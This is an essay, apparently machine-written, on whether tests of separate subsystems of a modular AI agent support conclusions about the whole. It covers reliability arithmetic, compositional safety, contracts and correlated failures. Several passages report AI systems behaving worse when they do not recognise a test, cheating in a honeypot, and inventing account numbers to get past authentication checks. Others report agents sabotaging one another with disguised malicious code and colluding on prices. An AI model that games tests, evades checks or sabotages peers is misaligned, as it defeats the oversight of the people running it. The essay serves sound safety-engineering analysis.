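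Testing can practically establish a very low error rate for some parts of an office agent, but not for others. Suppose the firm wants 95 per cent confidence that the payer, an ordinary program, sends at most one payment in a million to the wrong account. It needs three million trials without an error. At a tenth of a second each against a dummy bank, these would take three and a half days, and a script can check every result by comparing the account numbers. To get the same assurance about the reader, which reads the invoices, the firm would need three million invoices, or everything it receives in 300 days. At a minute per invoice, people would need 50,000 hours to prepare the correct answers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, concluded that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in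 every case.

Aircraft software meets its standard, but testing supplies only part of the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers first examine the software's design and construction until they have good reason to believe it has few or no faults. If they are 95 per cent confident of this, n hours of testing without a failure give them grounds to expect another 10n hours without one. Few aircraft fly in the first year of service, so that year might require confidence for only 100,000 hours, which would take 10,000 hours of testing. Each year of service without a failure then provides evidence for the following year.

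This approach is mostly unavailable for a language model, because its behaviour comes from training on examples and nobody understands its weights as engineers understand flight software. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise developers to rely on AI parts as little as possible and to surround them with guards, simpler components that monitor the AI while it runs. They say at least some guards should be conventional programs, and they argue that developers can have strong assurance in such a system, meaning failure rates around one in a billion, while assuming little about its AI parts.

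The payment program that rejects any account missing from the supplier records is a guard of this kind. It can prevent one of the worst results of a misreading, a payment to a stranger, though it doesn't make the reader more accurate. The method is weaker where the guard needs judgement. A few lines of code can compare account numbers, but a guard for a subagent that writes letters to suppliers would have to understand the letters, and would probably be another language model. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the same difficulty with self-driving cars, where a guard often needs AI to detect other vehicles.

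### Why a subsystem that passed can fail at work

All these calculations assume that the test resembles the subsystem's actual work. This is hard to arrange in a hierarchy, because other agents produce many of a subsystem's inputs. A developer can sample last year's invoices, but the orchestrator writes the note that accompanies each file at run time. In Yang and Shi's customer-service team, for example, the orchestrator often wrote malformed orders. A developer who had tested the database agent only with well-formed orders wouldn't have known how it would respond to malformed ones.

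These inputs can also change while the subsystem stays the same. If the firm gives the orchestrator a newer model, its notes may become longer or leave out a field, and the result from 3,000 invoices would apply only to the old notes. The AI Alliance expects integration tests to reveal exchanges that nobody foresaw, and advises developers to add them to the stand-ins and rerun the subsystem tests. Developers can also add messages recorded in live traces.

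A subsystem's test results also depend on the model's instructions and history. If one model serves as both reader and checker under different prompts, good results for the reader are weak evidence about the checker. If every test starts a fresh session but the deployed reader processes 200 invoices in one session, the tests cover only how it handles the first one. Bloomfield and Rushby name this kind of accumulated state as one reason past results may not predict future ones.

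Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes "caution that builds up" among the patterns that developers may need to address. An invoice reader with this pattern might mark more and more legible totals as "unreadable" as the day goes on, which a short test could miss. Starting every task fresh, as Drexler proposed in *Role Architectures*, would remove this difference between test and use. If a subagent needs a long memory, its tests have to include long histories too.

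### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests from its report on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests gave the model opportunities for blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. According to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the model often said it was in a test, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in similar real situations.

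The most recent figure is for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card, the safety document published with a release, reports test awareness in 43 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audits. The comparable figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36, 35 and 32 per cent, according to a LessWrong post (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026).

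An AI investigator examines each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A transcript counts towards the 43 per cent figure if it scores 6 or more, which means that the evidence links a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test. The model didn't necessarily behave deceptively in those audits. As cheema objects, the system card says little or nothing about whether test awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The figure also can't be applied directly to routine work such as reading invoices.

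*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a honeypot, a task designed to offer a chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

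The findings come from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. The extra line may have worked partly as a hint about what the testers wanted. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, a test made up of obvious traps would have made Fable 5.2 look more honest than it was.

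Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in AISI's investigation, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A developer who repairs a subsystem and then sees it pass the test it had failed may face the same uncertainty.

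### Whether narrow roles make better tests

Defenders of the modular design can reply that narrow roles make these problems much easier. The invoice reader sees one file and one note. A developer can replay both exactly as they arrived on a working day, in a fresh session, with the same prompt, settings and date. The model then has no way to tell the test from real work, however good it is at recognising tests. Developers testing a general assistant usually have to invent a whole situation, which contains clues that it is a test.

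Replay works less well for a subsystem that acts over many steps. A research subagent chooses its own searches, and a recording of yesterday's session doesn't include results for a new search. The developer then has to simulate the web, which brings back the clues, or allow access to the real one. Replay also covers only inputs that have already occurred, so it can't show how the reader will handle a layout that a supplier introduces next month.

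Narrow roles can also allow exhaustive tests. The AI Alliance calls free-form text the worst possible interface for testing, and recommends restricting inputs to permitted values wherever possible. Its example is a healthcare chatbot that gives the same fixed reply to every request for a prescription renewal. If a subagent receives only one of 50 supplier categories and one of six payment statuses, it has 300 possible inputs, and a developer can test each one many times. But language models are most useful for messy inputs that nobody can list in advance. An ordinary program could probably handle these 300 cases too, and the AI Alliance prefers conventional tools where they suffice.

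The AI Alliance offers all this as engineering advice, without measurements. Yang and Shi's experiment only partly supports the reply. They scored the orders passing between agents separately from the final results, which exposed the missing tool definitions, a defect the overall success rate couldn't have identified. But the database agent still received orders it couldn't carry out, even though its role was already narrow.

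## Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Suppose the reader, the checker and the payer have all passed their tests. The argument's third premise is that these results support a conclusion about the assembled agent. Working out how often the agent does its job correctly is mostly arithmetic. Safety is different, because subsystems can do harm together even when each one meets its contract. A developer can still reach a sound conclusion about the whole agent's safety, but only if the contracts cover interactions between the subsystems, and such contracts are hard to write for language models.

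### Twenty steps at 99 per cent

If a task needs twenty steps, and each independently succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20). Engineers call this a series system, meaning one that works only if every part works. To raise the whole task's success rate to 99 per cent, a developer would have to cut the failure rate of every step from one in 100 to about one in 2,000.

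A checker can reduce the number of errors. Suppose the reader gets one amount in 1,000 wrong and the checker catches 95 per cent of wrong amounts. The agent then pays a wrong amount on about one invoice in 20,000, which is one every two days for a firm that handles 10,000 invoices a day. This is the result expected from the third premise. But the calculation assumes that the checker catches the reader's real mistakes as often as it caught the mistakes in its test. If the reader mistakenly returns the net price for one supplier, and the firm's orders with that supplier also list net prices, the checker will answer "Match" every time.

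Subsystems that share a model may also fail together. If twenty steps each succeed 99 per cent of the time and we don't assume that their failures are independent, we can conclude only that the whole task succeeds between 80 and 99 per cent of the time. The rate is 80 per cent if no two steps ever fail in the same run, and 99 per cent if they always fail together.

### Accidents in which no part fails

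These calculations only count failures. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that many accidents in complex systems happen without any component failing. She calls them component interaction accidents. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999. The lander was supposed to descend on its engines and switch them off when sensors in its legs detected the ground. The legs unfolded high above the surface, and the movement could make the sensors give a brief false signal. This was expected, but the requirements for the landing software didn't mention it, so as far as the programmers knew, a signal meant that the lander was on the ground. In the most probable reconstruction, the software stored the false signal and shut down the engines about 40 metres up.

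The legs behaved as their designers expected and the software followed its specification, so testing the legs alone or the software against its requirements would have revealed no defect.

The invoice agent could have an accident of the same kind. Say the payer's contract requires it to send the bank one instruction per assignment, wait 30 seconds, and return either the bank's confirmation or an error. The orchestrator's contract requires it to repeat any assignment that returns an error. If the bank takes 40 seconds to confirm a payment, the payer will already have returned an error, so the orchestrator will assign the payment again and the furniture supplier will be paid twice. Neither subsystem has broken its contract. The accident happens because the people who built the payer used "error" to mean "no confirmation yet", while the people who built the orchestrator took it to mean "no payment".

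### Spera's three-point counterexample

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes the problem with a mathematical model simple enough to work through by hand. The model has a finite set of capabilities, such as searching for flights or issuing a refund, and a set of rules. Each rule has preconditions and effects, which are themselves capabilities. A rule fires only when all its preconditions are available, and its effects then become available too. Once a capability is available, it stays available.

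The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything that A can lead to. We compute it by starting with A, adding the effects of every rule whose preconditions are all present, and repeating until nothing new appears. The designer marks some capabilities as forbidden, and a starting set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

Suppose there are three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where only f is forbidden, and a single rule by which u₁ and u₂ together give f. An agent with only u₁ can't use the rule, so cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe. An agent with only u₂ is safe for the same reason. But cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which proves that two safe agents can be unsafe together.

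The counterexample depends on a rule with at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, each new capability would come from a single starting capability through a chain of rules. Then if two agents could reach a forbidden capability together, one of them could already have reached it alone.

Adding one subagent to the invoice agent is enough to reproduce the counterexample. Suppose the firm uses the version in which the payer rejects any account missing from the supplier records, and adds an updater to keep those records current. The updater can change an account number but can't move money (u₁), while the payer can pay any account in the records but can't change the records (u₂). Together they can pay a stranger (f), even though the payer's check still works.

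A slightly more detailed model shows that testing pairs isn't enough either. The updater would enter a stranger's account number only if someone supplied it, for example in an email that the orchestrator takes from the inbox. The model therefore has two rules. If the system receives outside email and can change records, a stranger's account can get into the records. If a stranger's account is in the records and the system can make payments, it can pay the stranger.

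| Capabilities at the start | What the rules add | Can the agent pay a stranger? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside email, changing records | A stranger's account in the records | No |
| Outside email, paying | Nothing | No |
| Changing records, paying | Nothing | No |
| All three | A stranger's account in the records, then a payment to the stranger | Yes |

A developer who examined every pair of subsystems for a way to pay a stranger wouldn't find one.

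Spera acknowledges that this fact is old. Logicians have known it since at least the 1970s, and security researchers have spent decades studying attackers who combine permissions that are harmless separately. Accountants guard against the same problem by forbidding the person who edits the supplier list from also approving payments. The new contribution Spera claims is a precise version of this fact for AI agents, with methods for checking them.

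The theorem shows that knowing each part is safe is not enough to conclude that the whole is safe. It doesn't show that any particular hierarchy is unsafe. The remedy within the same model is to compute the closure of all the subsystems' capabilities together. This takes a number of steps proportional to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of preconditions in a rule. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with up to four preconditions each, that is about 21,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

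The hard part is knowing the rules. A developer can list what an ordinary payment program can do, but nobody can write a complete list for a language model with access to a web browser and a command line, and a check on an incomplete list may miss a dangerous combination. The closure also shows only what is possible, not how likely it is. Any agent that pays bills could pay a wrong one, so the designer has to choose the forbidden capabilities carefully or the check will reject every useful design.

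### How common joint preconditions are, and how hard they are to check

Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tasks that require several software tools, to find out how often real tasks have joint preconditions. In 42.6 per cent of the runs (95 per cent confidence interval 39.4 to 45.8), at least one step needed two or more earlier capabilities at once. The share was 47.4 per cent in one collection and 36.5 per cent in the other.

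This figure measures opportunities for harm, and none of the 900 runs is evidence of an accident. Most joint preconditions are harmless, as in Spera's example of a travel agent that needs a customer profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can find the best price. An automatic rule identified the joint preconditions in the first collection, where two people checked a tenth of the runs and mostly agreed with each other. A repeat of the study on two further collections was still pending. The figure does rule out the objection that joint preconditions are too rare in practice for the theorem to matter.

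The paper also finds that deciding whether a set of capabilities leads to anything new through a joint rule is P-complete. Such a problem can be solved in reasonable time, but computer scientists believe that dividing the work among many processors can't speed it up greatly. Spera takes this as a formal reason why auditing each agent separately can't replace auditing them all together.

A second result concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if any one member is removed. The paper states that recognising such a set is coNP-complete, which would make it infeasible for large systems under standard assumptions. This can't be right unless P = NP, because a program can test a set of ten members with eleven runs of a fast procedure, computing the closure of the full set and then of each of the ten sets that remain after removing one member.

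Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is hard because there can be so many. If a harm requires twenty intermediate capabilities, and each is available from either of two subsystems, there are more than a million such sets. But a firm doesn't need the full list to check one particular agent, so the practical outlook is better than the paper suggests.

The paper's own counterexample disproves another of its theorems, that each added capability brings diminishing returns. Adding u₂ to nothing yields one capability, but adding it to u₁ yields two. The main result doesn't depend on either of these claims.

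Developers often add tools to an agent after first checking it, and they must then update the check. The follow-up paper *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) shows that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a language for querying databases. Established database methods can therefore update the result after a change without recomputing everything. When the firm adds the updater, a program can apply the rules to the new capability and report that paying a stranger is now possible.

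### Contracts that cover the interactions

Engineers who build systems from contracts answer the counterexample by arguing that a conclusion about the whole does follow from facts about the parts if those facts include what each part needs from the others. They call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

A contract here is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours that satisfy the assumptions and G is the set that satisfy the guarantee. A subsystem M fulfils the contract if ⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ Ā, where ⟦M⟧ is the set of behaviours M can produce and Ā is the set of behaviours outside A. This means M must keep its guarantee whenever the assumptions hold. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies this definition to language-model agents, whose behaviours are the sequences of tool calls they can produce. In its example, an agent has to keep refunds within an authorised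 limit, on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid information about the limit.

For subsystems that work one after another, the rule for combining contracts has four conditions:

1. The surroundings satisfy the first subsystem's assumptions.
2. Each subsystem keeps its guarantee whenever its assumptions hold.
3. The assumptions of each later subsystem follow from the surroundings and from guarantees already established.
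4. The guarantees together imply the safety property that the designer wants.

If all four conditions hold, the whole system has the property. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a paper on security checks for agent pipelines, includes a version of the third condition: every guarantee a component requires must come from the starting point or a valid predecessor.

When two subsystems depend on each other, a careless argument can be circular. If it shows only that the orchestrator behaves correctly when the payer does, and vice versa, both could still misbehave. The usual solution is to show that both start correctly, and that each keeps its guarantee at the next step as long as the other has kept its own up to now, so neither can be the first to fail.

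For the invoice agent, the safety property is that money goes only to accounts belonging to real suppliers. The payer guarantees to pay only accounts in the supplier records, and it assumes that every account in the records belongs to the supplier named beside it. The updater guarantees that the records agree with the latest email from each supplier's address. That guarantee doesn't imply the payer's assumption, because a thief can forge an email or take over a supplier's mailbox. The third condition therefore fails, and the designer finds this by analysis before the agent makes any payments.

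The designer can then strengthen the updater's contract so that an account number changes only after a clerk has telephoned the supplier on a number already on file. If the clerk's check is sound and no other subsystem can write to the records, the records contain only suppliers' accounts, the payer's assumption holds, and the conclusion follows. *CONTINUITY* gives a general condition for such cases, which is that a protected field may take a value from untrusted data only with a specific release for that value and that field. Here, the phone call would justify the release.

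The same exercise reveals the cause of the double payment. The orchestrator assumes that "error" means no money has left the account, but the payer doesn't guarantee this. Similarly, the Mars Polar Lander's software assumed that a signal from the legs meant contact with the ground, which the legs didn't guarantee.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) extends the method to hierarchies with several levels. A designer combines the guarantees of two modules, checks whatever the combination adds, and obtains a larger module with guarantees of the same form that can be used one level up. The proofs cover reference executions of the modules' tools, and isolation extends them to arbitrary agents, so nobody has to prove anything about the language model. If a payment provider changes its access policy, the designer can use this structure to trace which contracts relied on the old one.

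Spera anticipates this reply, pointing out that assume-guarantee reasoning checks a fixed system against a property that someone has written down, whereas agents can acquire capabilities as they run. This is a good objection if a firm checks its contracts once and then lets agents install their own tools, but it is much weaker if the firm fixes the list of subsystems and repeats the check with every addition. Spera also notes, correctly, that neither component in the counterexample violates its guarantee. The third condition is meant to catch such cases, and it does so in the invoice agent once the payer's assumption is written down.

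### What is hard to specify for a language model

Designers find it easiest to specify order and permissions. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 16 properties for an orchestrator and 14 for the subtasks it hands out, all in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. In its example of a financial planner, one agent may not invest money until another has calculated the risk. The invoice agent needs the same kind of property to prevent the payer from acting before the checker has answered.

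Such properties are useful because ordinary planning software can get the order wrong. Spera ran a conventional workflow planner on traces whose branches finished at different times. In 38.2 per cent of the cases with joint preconditions, the planner started a step before all the preconditions were present. But a rule about order is satisfied as soon as the checker answers, even if the answer is wrong. The payer needs "Match" to mean that the firm owes this amount to this supplier, and no short program can verify that.

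A designer might ask a language model to translate such requirements into formal ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning, though it gives this figure the lowest of four certainty ratings. Several studies found that more than 90 per cent of translations into a form of temporal logic were grammatically correct, but a grammatically correct specification with the wrong meaning can pass every later check.

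Some requirements are also impossible to monitor as written. One example is a guarantee that every invoice the orchestrator holds back will eventually reach a clerk. However long an invoice has been waiting, the orchestrator could still send it tomorrow, so a monitor can never detect that the guarantee has failed. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* uses the status "active" for runs in which nothing has permanently failed but an obligation may still be pending. The designer has to add a deadline, such as two working days, to make the requirement enforceable.

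A more basic difficulty is that a language model's guarantees hold only most of the time. *Position* (2026) argues that safe deployment requires probabilistic assume-guarantee contracts, which computer scientists had developed for other uncertain systems by 2011. In a simple version, let εᵢ be the probability that, in one run, subsystem i breaks its guarantee while its assumptions hold. If the whole fails, some subsystem was the first to break its guarantee, and its assumptions still held at that moment. The probability that the whole fails is therefore at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ. With twenty subsystems at 1 per cent each, the whole keeps its guarantees at least 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the failures are independent.

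This would rescue the third premise for language models if developers could measure each εᵢ. But each measured value has to hold for the messages the other subsystems actually send, and tests with stand-ins only approximate those messages.

The same problem arises over the course of a whole task. One study in the review by Dantas and colleagues placed a monitor on agents that handled customers' transactions. The monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of actions that broke the rules, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, they made up account numbers or policy codes to get past the authentication checks, and when those were blocked too, they made up more. Many of the tasks counted as failures therefore stalled without causing harm. The study used two open-weight models, nobody has replicated its exact figures, and the review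 again gives it the lowest certainty rating. Even so, it shows that blocking most forbidden actions doesn't ensure that an agent completes the task safely and correctly.

Dantas and colleagues list assume-guarantee contracts for agents with unpredictable behaviour as an open problem. Assume-guarantee reasoning is sound, and a firm can use it now wherever ordinary programs enforce the guarantees, as with the payer's list of accounts. Where a guarantee depends on a model's judgement, the contract can still reveal mismatched assumptions, but it doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

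### What groups of agents did in Anthropic's experiments

Contracts help with interactions that a designer can foresee. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes some that would have been hard to foresee from one agent's behaviour.

In one experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite a server program, each in a different programming language. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth. The copies weren't told about one another and had four hours to work. Anthropic ran 120 such episodes per model. With every model tested, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing the competing processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

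Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had first locked the others out. Each agent's task was harmless by itself, and an agent working alone would have had nobody to sabotage. In contract terms, each agent assumed without any guarantee that nobody else was changing the program.

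A second experiment tested how well agents share information. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while the facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

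This result suggests that hierarchies could fail in the same way, because an orchestrator also depends on which information its subagents report. If three subagents praise a supplier and a fourth finds that it has gone bankrupt, the outcome depends on whether the fourth reports this and whether the orchestrator gives it enough weight. Testing each subagent's answers separately wouldn't show whether either will happen.

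In a third experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A single agent behaving like this might do no noticeable damage. In a fourth experiment, three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still colluded by matching prices to the penny on a public board.

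A subsystem test can detect some of the weaknesses behind such failures. Anthropic also gave a single agent four scripted informants, one of which lied at a fixed rate, and scored its decisions about matters it couldn't observe directly, such as which route to take. As the lying increased, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. This test of one subsystem with stand-ins measures gullibility well, and a test with a scripted rival could probably reveal a readiness to sabotage. But scripted tests can't show where an exchange between real agents will lead, such as whether rivals reach a truce or competitors settle on a common price. The developer also has to think of including a lying informant or a rival.

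Most of these experiments differ from the invoice agent because their agents were equals. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. This supports the modular design. In another experiment, however, groups of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game, and naming one of them chief executive in the prompt made little difference. The games were bad in every version. A hierarchy may help more through its narrow interfaces than through its chain of command.

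### Removing an interaction to see what it did

When a group of agents fails, the grouping may not be the cause, because the same model might have failed alone. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes four roles that interaction can play in a failure. The distinction is based on whether the failure remains when a tester removes the interaction.

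| Role of the interaction | When the tester removes it | Example in the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited effect | The failure stays about the same | The reader obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice, as it would alone |
| Amplified effect | The failure is rarer or does less damage | The reader's wrong account number costs money because a payer acts on it |
| Composition-induced effect | The failure disappears | The updater and the payer together pay a stranger |
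| Structurally multi-agent effect | The comparison has no meaning | Two checkers that should approve payments independently copy each other |

The last row needs a different comparison, because testing whether checkers are independent requires at least two of them. The tester has to keep the group and change how the checkers interact, for example by hiding each checker's answer from the other.

Anthropic's hidden-facts experiment compared groups of agents with a single agent that had all the facts. The single agent almost always succeeded, so the groups' low scores come from dividing the facts among several agents, not from the difficulty of the choice. Price collusion belongs in the last row because a single seller has nobody to collude with. The review's example of a composition-induced effect is an attack that splits a harmful prompt into harmless-looking fragments. The researchers tested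 each fragment alone and then the combination, which isolates the effect of combining them.

Few security evaluations test how interaction between agents contributes to a failure. Yang and colleagues audited the 44 works in their collection that mainly evaluate security. In 21 of these, a similar failure can occur in a single agent, so a comparison with one agent would show whether interaction made it worse. Only six made that comparison. In 36 works, including some of the 21, the failure had no single-agent counterpart, so the right test was to vary the relation between the agents, which twelve did. The works that ran neither test show that an attack succeeds against a group of agents, but not what the group contributed to its success.

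This weakens the evidence on both sides of the third premise. Some failures of multi-agent systems may be inherited from a single model, so a critic can't cite every failure as proof that composition is dangerous, nor can a defender assume that the failures are inherited. Yang and colleagues add that interaction sometimes makes a system more secure, depending on the models, the roles and the property at stake. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, did compare an orchestrator working alone with the same orchestrator relying on a weaker subagent, and found that the combination is about as safe as the weaker of the two.

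A hierarchy with separate permissions makes this comparison fairly easy. The firm can replay a month of emails and invoices against a dummy bank, first with the updater connected and then without it. If payments to unknown accounts occur only in the first run, the fault lies in the combination, and the firm could not have found it by testing the updater and the payer separately.

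## When subsystems fail together

Adding up the failure rates of an agent's subsystems gives a valid upper limit on the chance that at least one fails, whether or not the failures are related. Multiplying the rates to get the chance that they all fail together is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the invoice firm adds a second checker, and each checker misses one bad invoice in 100. If the checkers failed independently, only one bad invoice in 10,000 would get past both, but two language models rarely fail independently.

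### Isolated agents with the same weakness

Two failures are independent if one happening doesn't change the probability of the other. For example, if two invoice checkers fail independently and the second has a 1 per cent chance of missing a bad invoice, it still has a 1 per cent chance of missing one that the first has missed.

Isolation can stop one checker from corrupting the other. But even in separate sandboxes (sealed-off software environments) with no channel between them, both checkers could mistake the same net price for a total because they run the same model. This is a common-cause failure, in which several subsystems fail at once for the same reason. The cause could also be a document that both checkers read, or an ambiguous instruction in both prompts.

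Isolation removes one source of dependence between subsystems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes "conformity bias", where agents reinforce one another's errors, and "monoculture collapse", where agents built on similar models share vulnerabilities. Hiding each checker's answer from the other prevents conformity bias, but checkers built on similar models can still share vulnerabilities.

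Even quite different checkers can fail together because some invoices are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of bad invoices are hard to spot, each checker misses a tenth of the hard ones, and neither ever misses an easy one. Each then misses 1 per cent of bad invoices overall. If they err independently on each hard invoice, they both miss 1 per cent of the hard ones. That is one bad invoice in 1,000, ten times the rate given by multiplying their overall miss rates. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment that gave eight language-model classifiers 20 prompts, 100 times each. Repeated answers to the same prompt looked independent for 19 of the 20 prompts, about as many as expected if all were independent, but the classifiers' answers were correlated across prompts.

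### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for shared causes, called the beta-factor model. Let q be the probability that one checker misses a bad invoice, and β the share of its misses that have a cause common to both checkers. The probability that both miss the invoice is

P = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers misses with a common cause, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. If q is 1 per cent and a tenth of the misses have a common cause, P is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925. The second checker then makes the firm about nine times safer, whereas multiplying the two miss rates would give a factor of 100.

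| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two checkers both miss | Three checkers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,904 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 30% | 1 in 328 | 1 in 333 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The last column assumes that a common cause affects all three checkers. Once β reaches a tenth, a third checker of the same kind adds almost no benefit, and the firm would do better to reduce the misses that the checkers share.

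Testing each checker on its own sample gives an estimate of q but no information about β. To estimate β, the developer has to give both checkers the same bad invoices and count how many get past both. With 3,000 bad invoices, the expected number of joint misses is about 0.3 if the checkers fail independently and about three if β is 10 per cent. A test with no joint misses would be fairly good evidence that β is below 10 per cent, but very weak evidence that it is zero.

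### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Spare copies work well for hardware because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this doesn't mean they work for software, whose failures come from design faults. Two copies of a program contain the same bugs. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification and the versions vote. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separate programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed.

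*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

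The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such tests if the versions had failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

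The shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in versions from both universities, so having the same teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson stressed that they had studied only one small program, and that voting might still be worthwhile even though it would deliver less than the theory predicted.

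Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the same specification to 69 combinations of AI coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of them failed on the same input 429 times in a million random inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many computed the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. Programs from different vendors and in different languages made this mistake.

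Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. This is a real gain, though more than half of the 387 came from one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, which any two sound programs could outvote. At the 95th percentile the count fell only from 429 to 419, probably because voting doesn't remove a mistake that most of a group shares, so two programs with the circle mistake outvote a correct third.

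### How often language models share an error

The largest study of shared errors among language models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

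When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on HELM and 42 per cent of the time on the Hugging Face questions. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced matches 33 and 13 per cent of the time, respectively. Part of the excess must come from some wrong answers being more tempting than others, but a tempting wrong answer can still make both of a firm's models fail together. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their developers and architectures differed, which suggests that progress in AI may be making models' errors more alike.

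These percentages can't serve as β, because they describe which wrong answers two models give when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is more relevant to the question about checkers. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and the majority of 100 human annotators defined the right answer. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.39. For k = 9 models, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent voters, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), gives 2.2.

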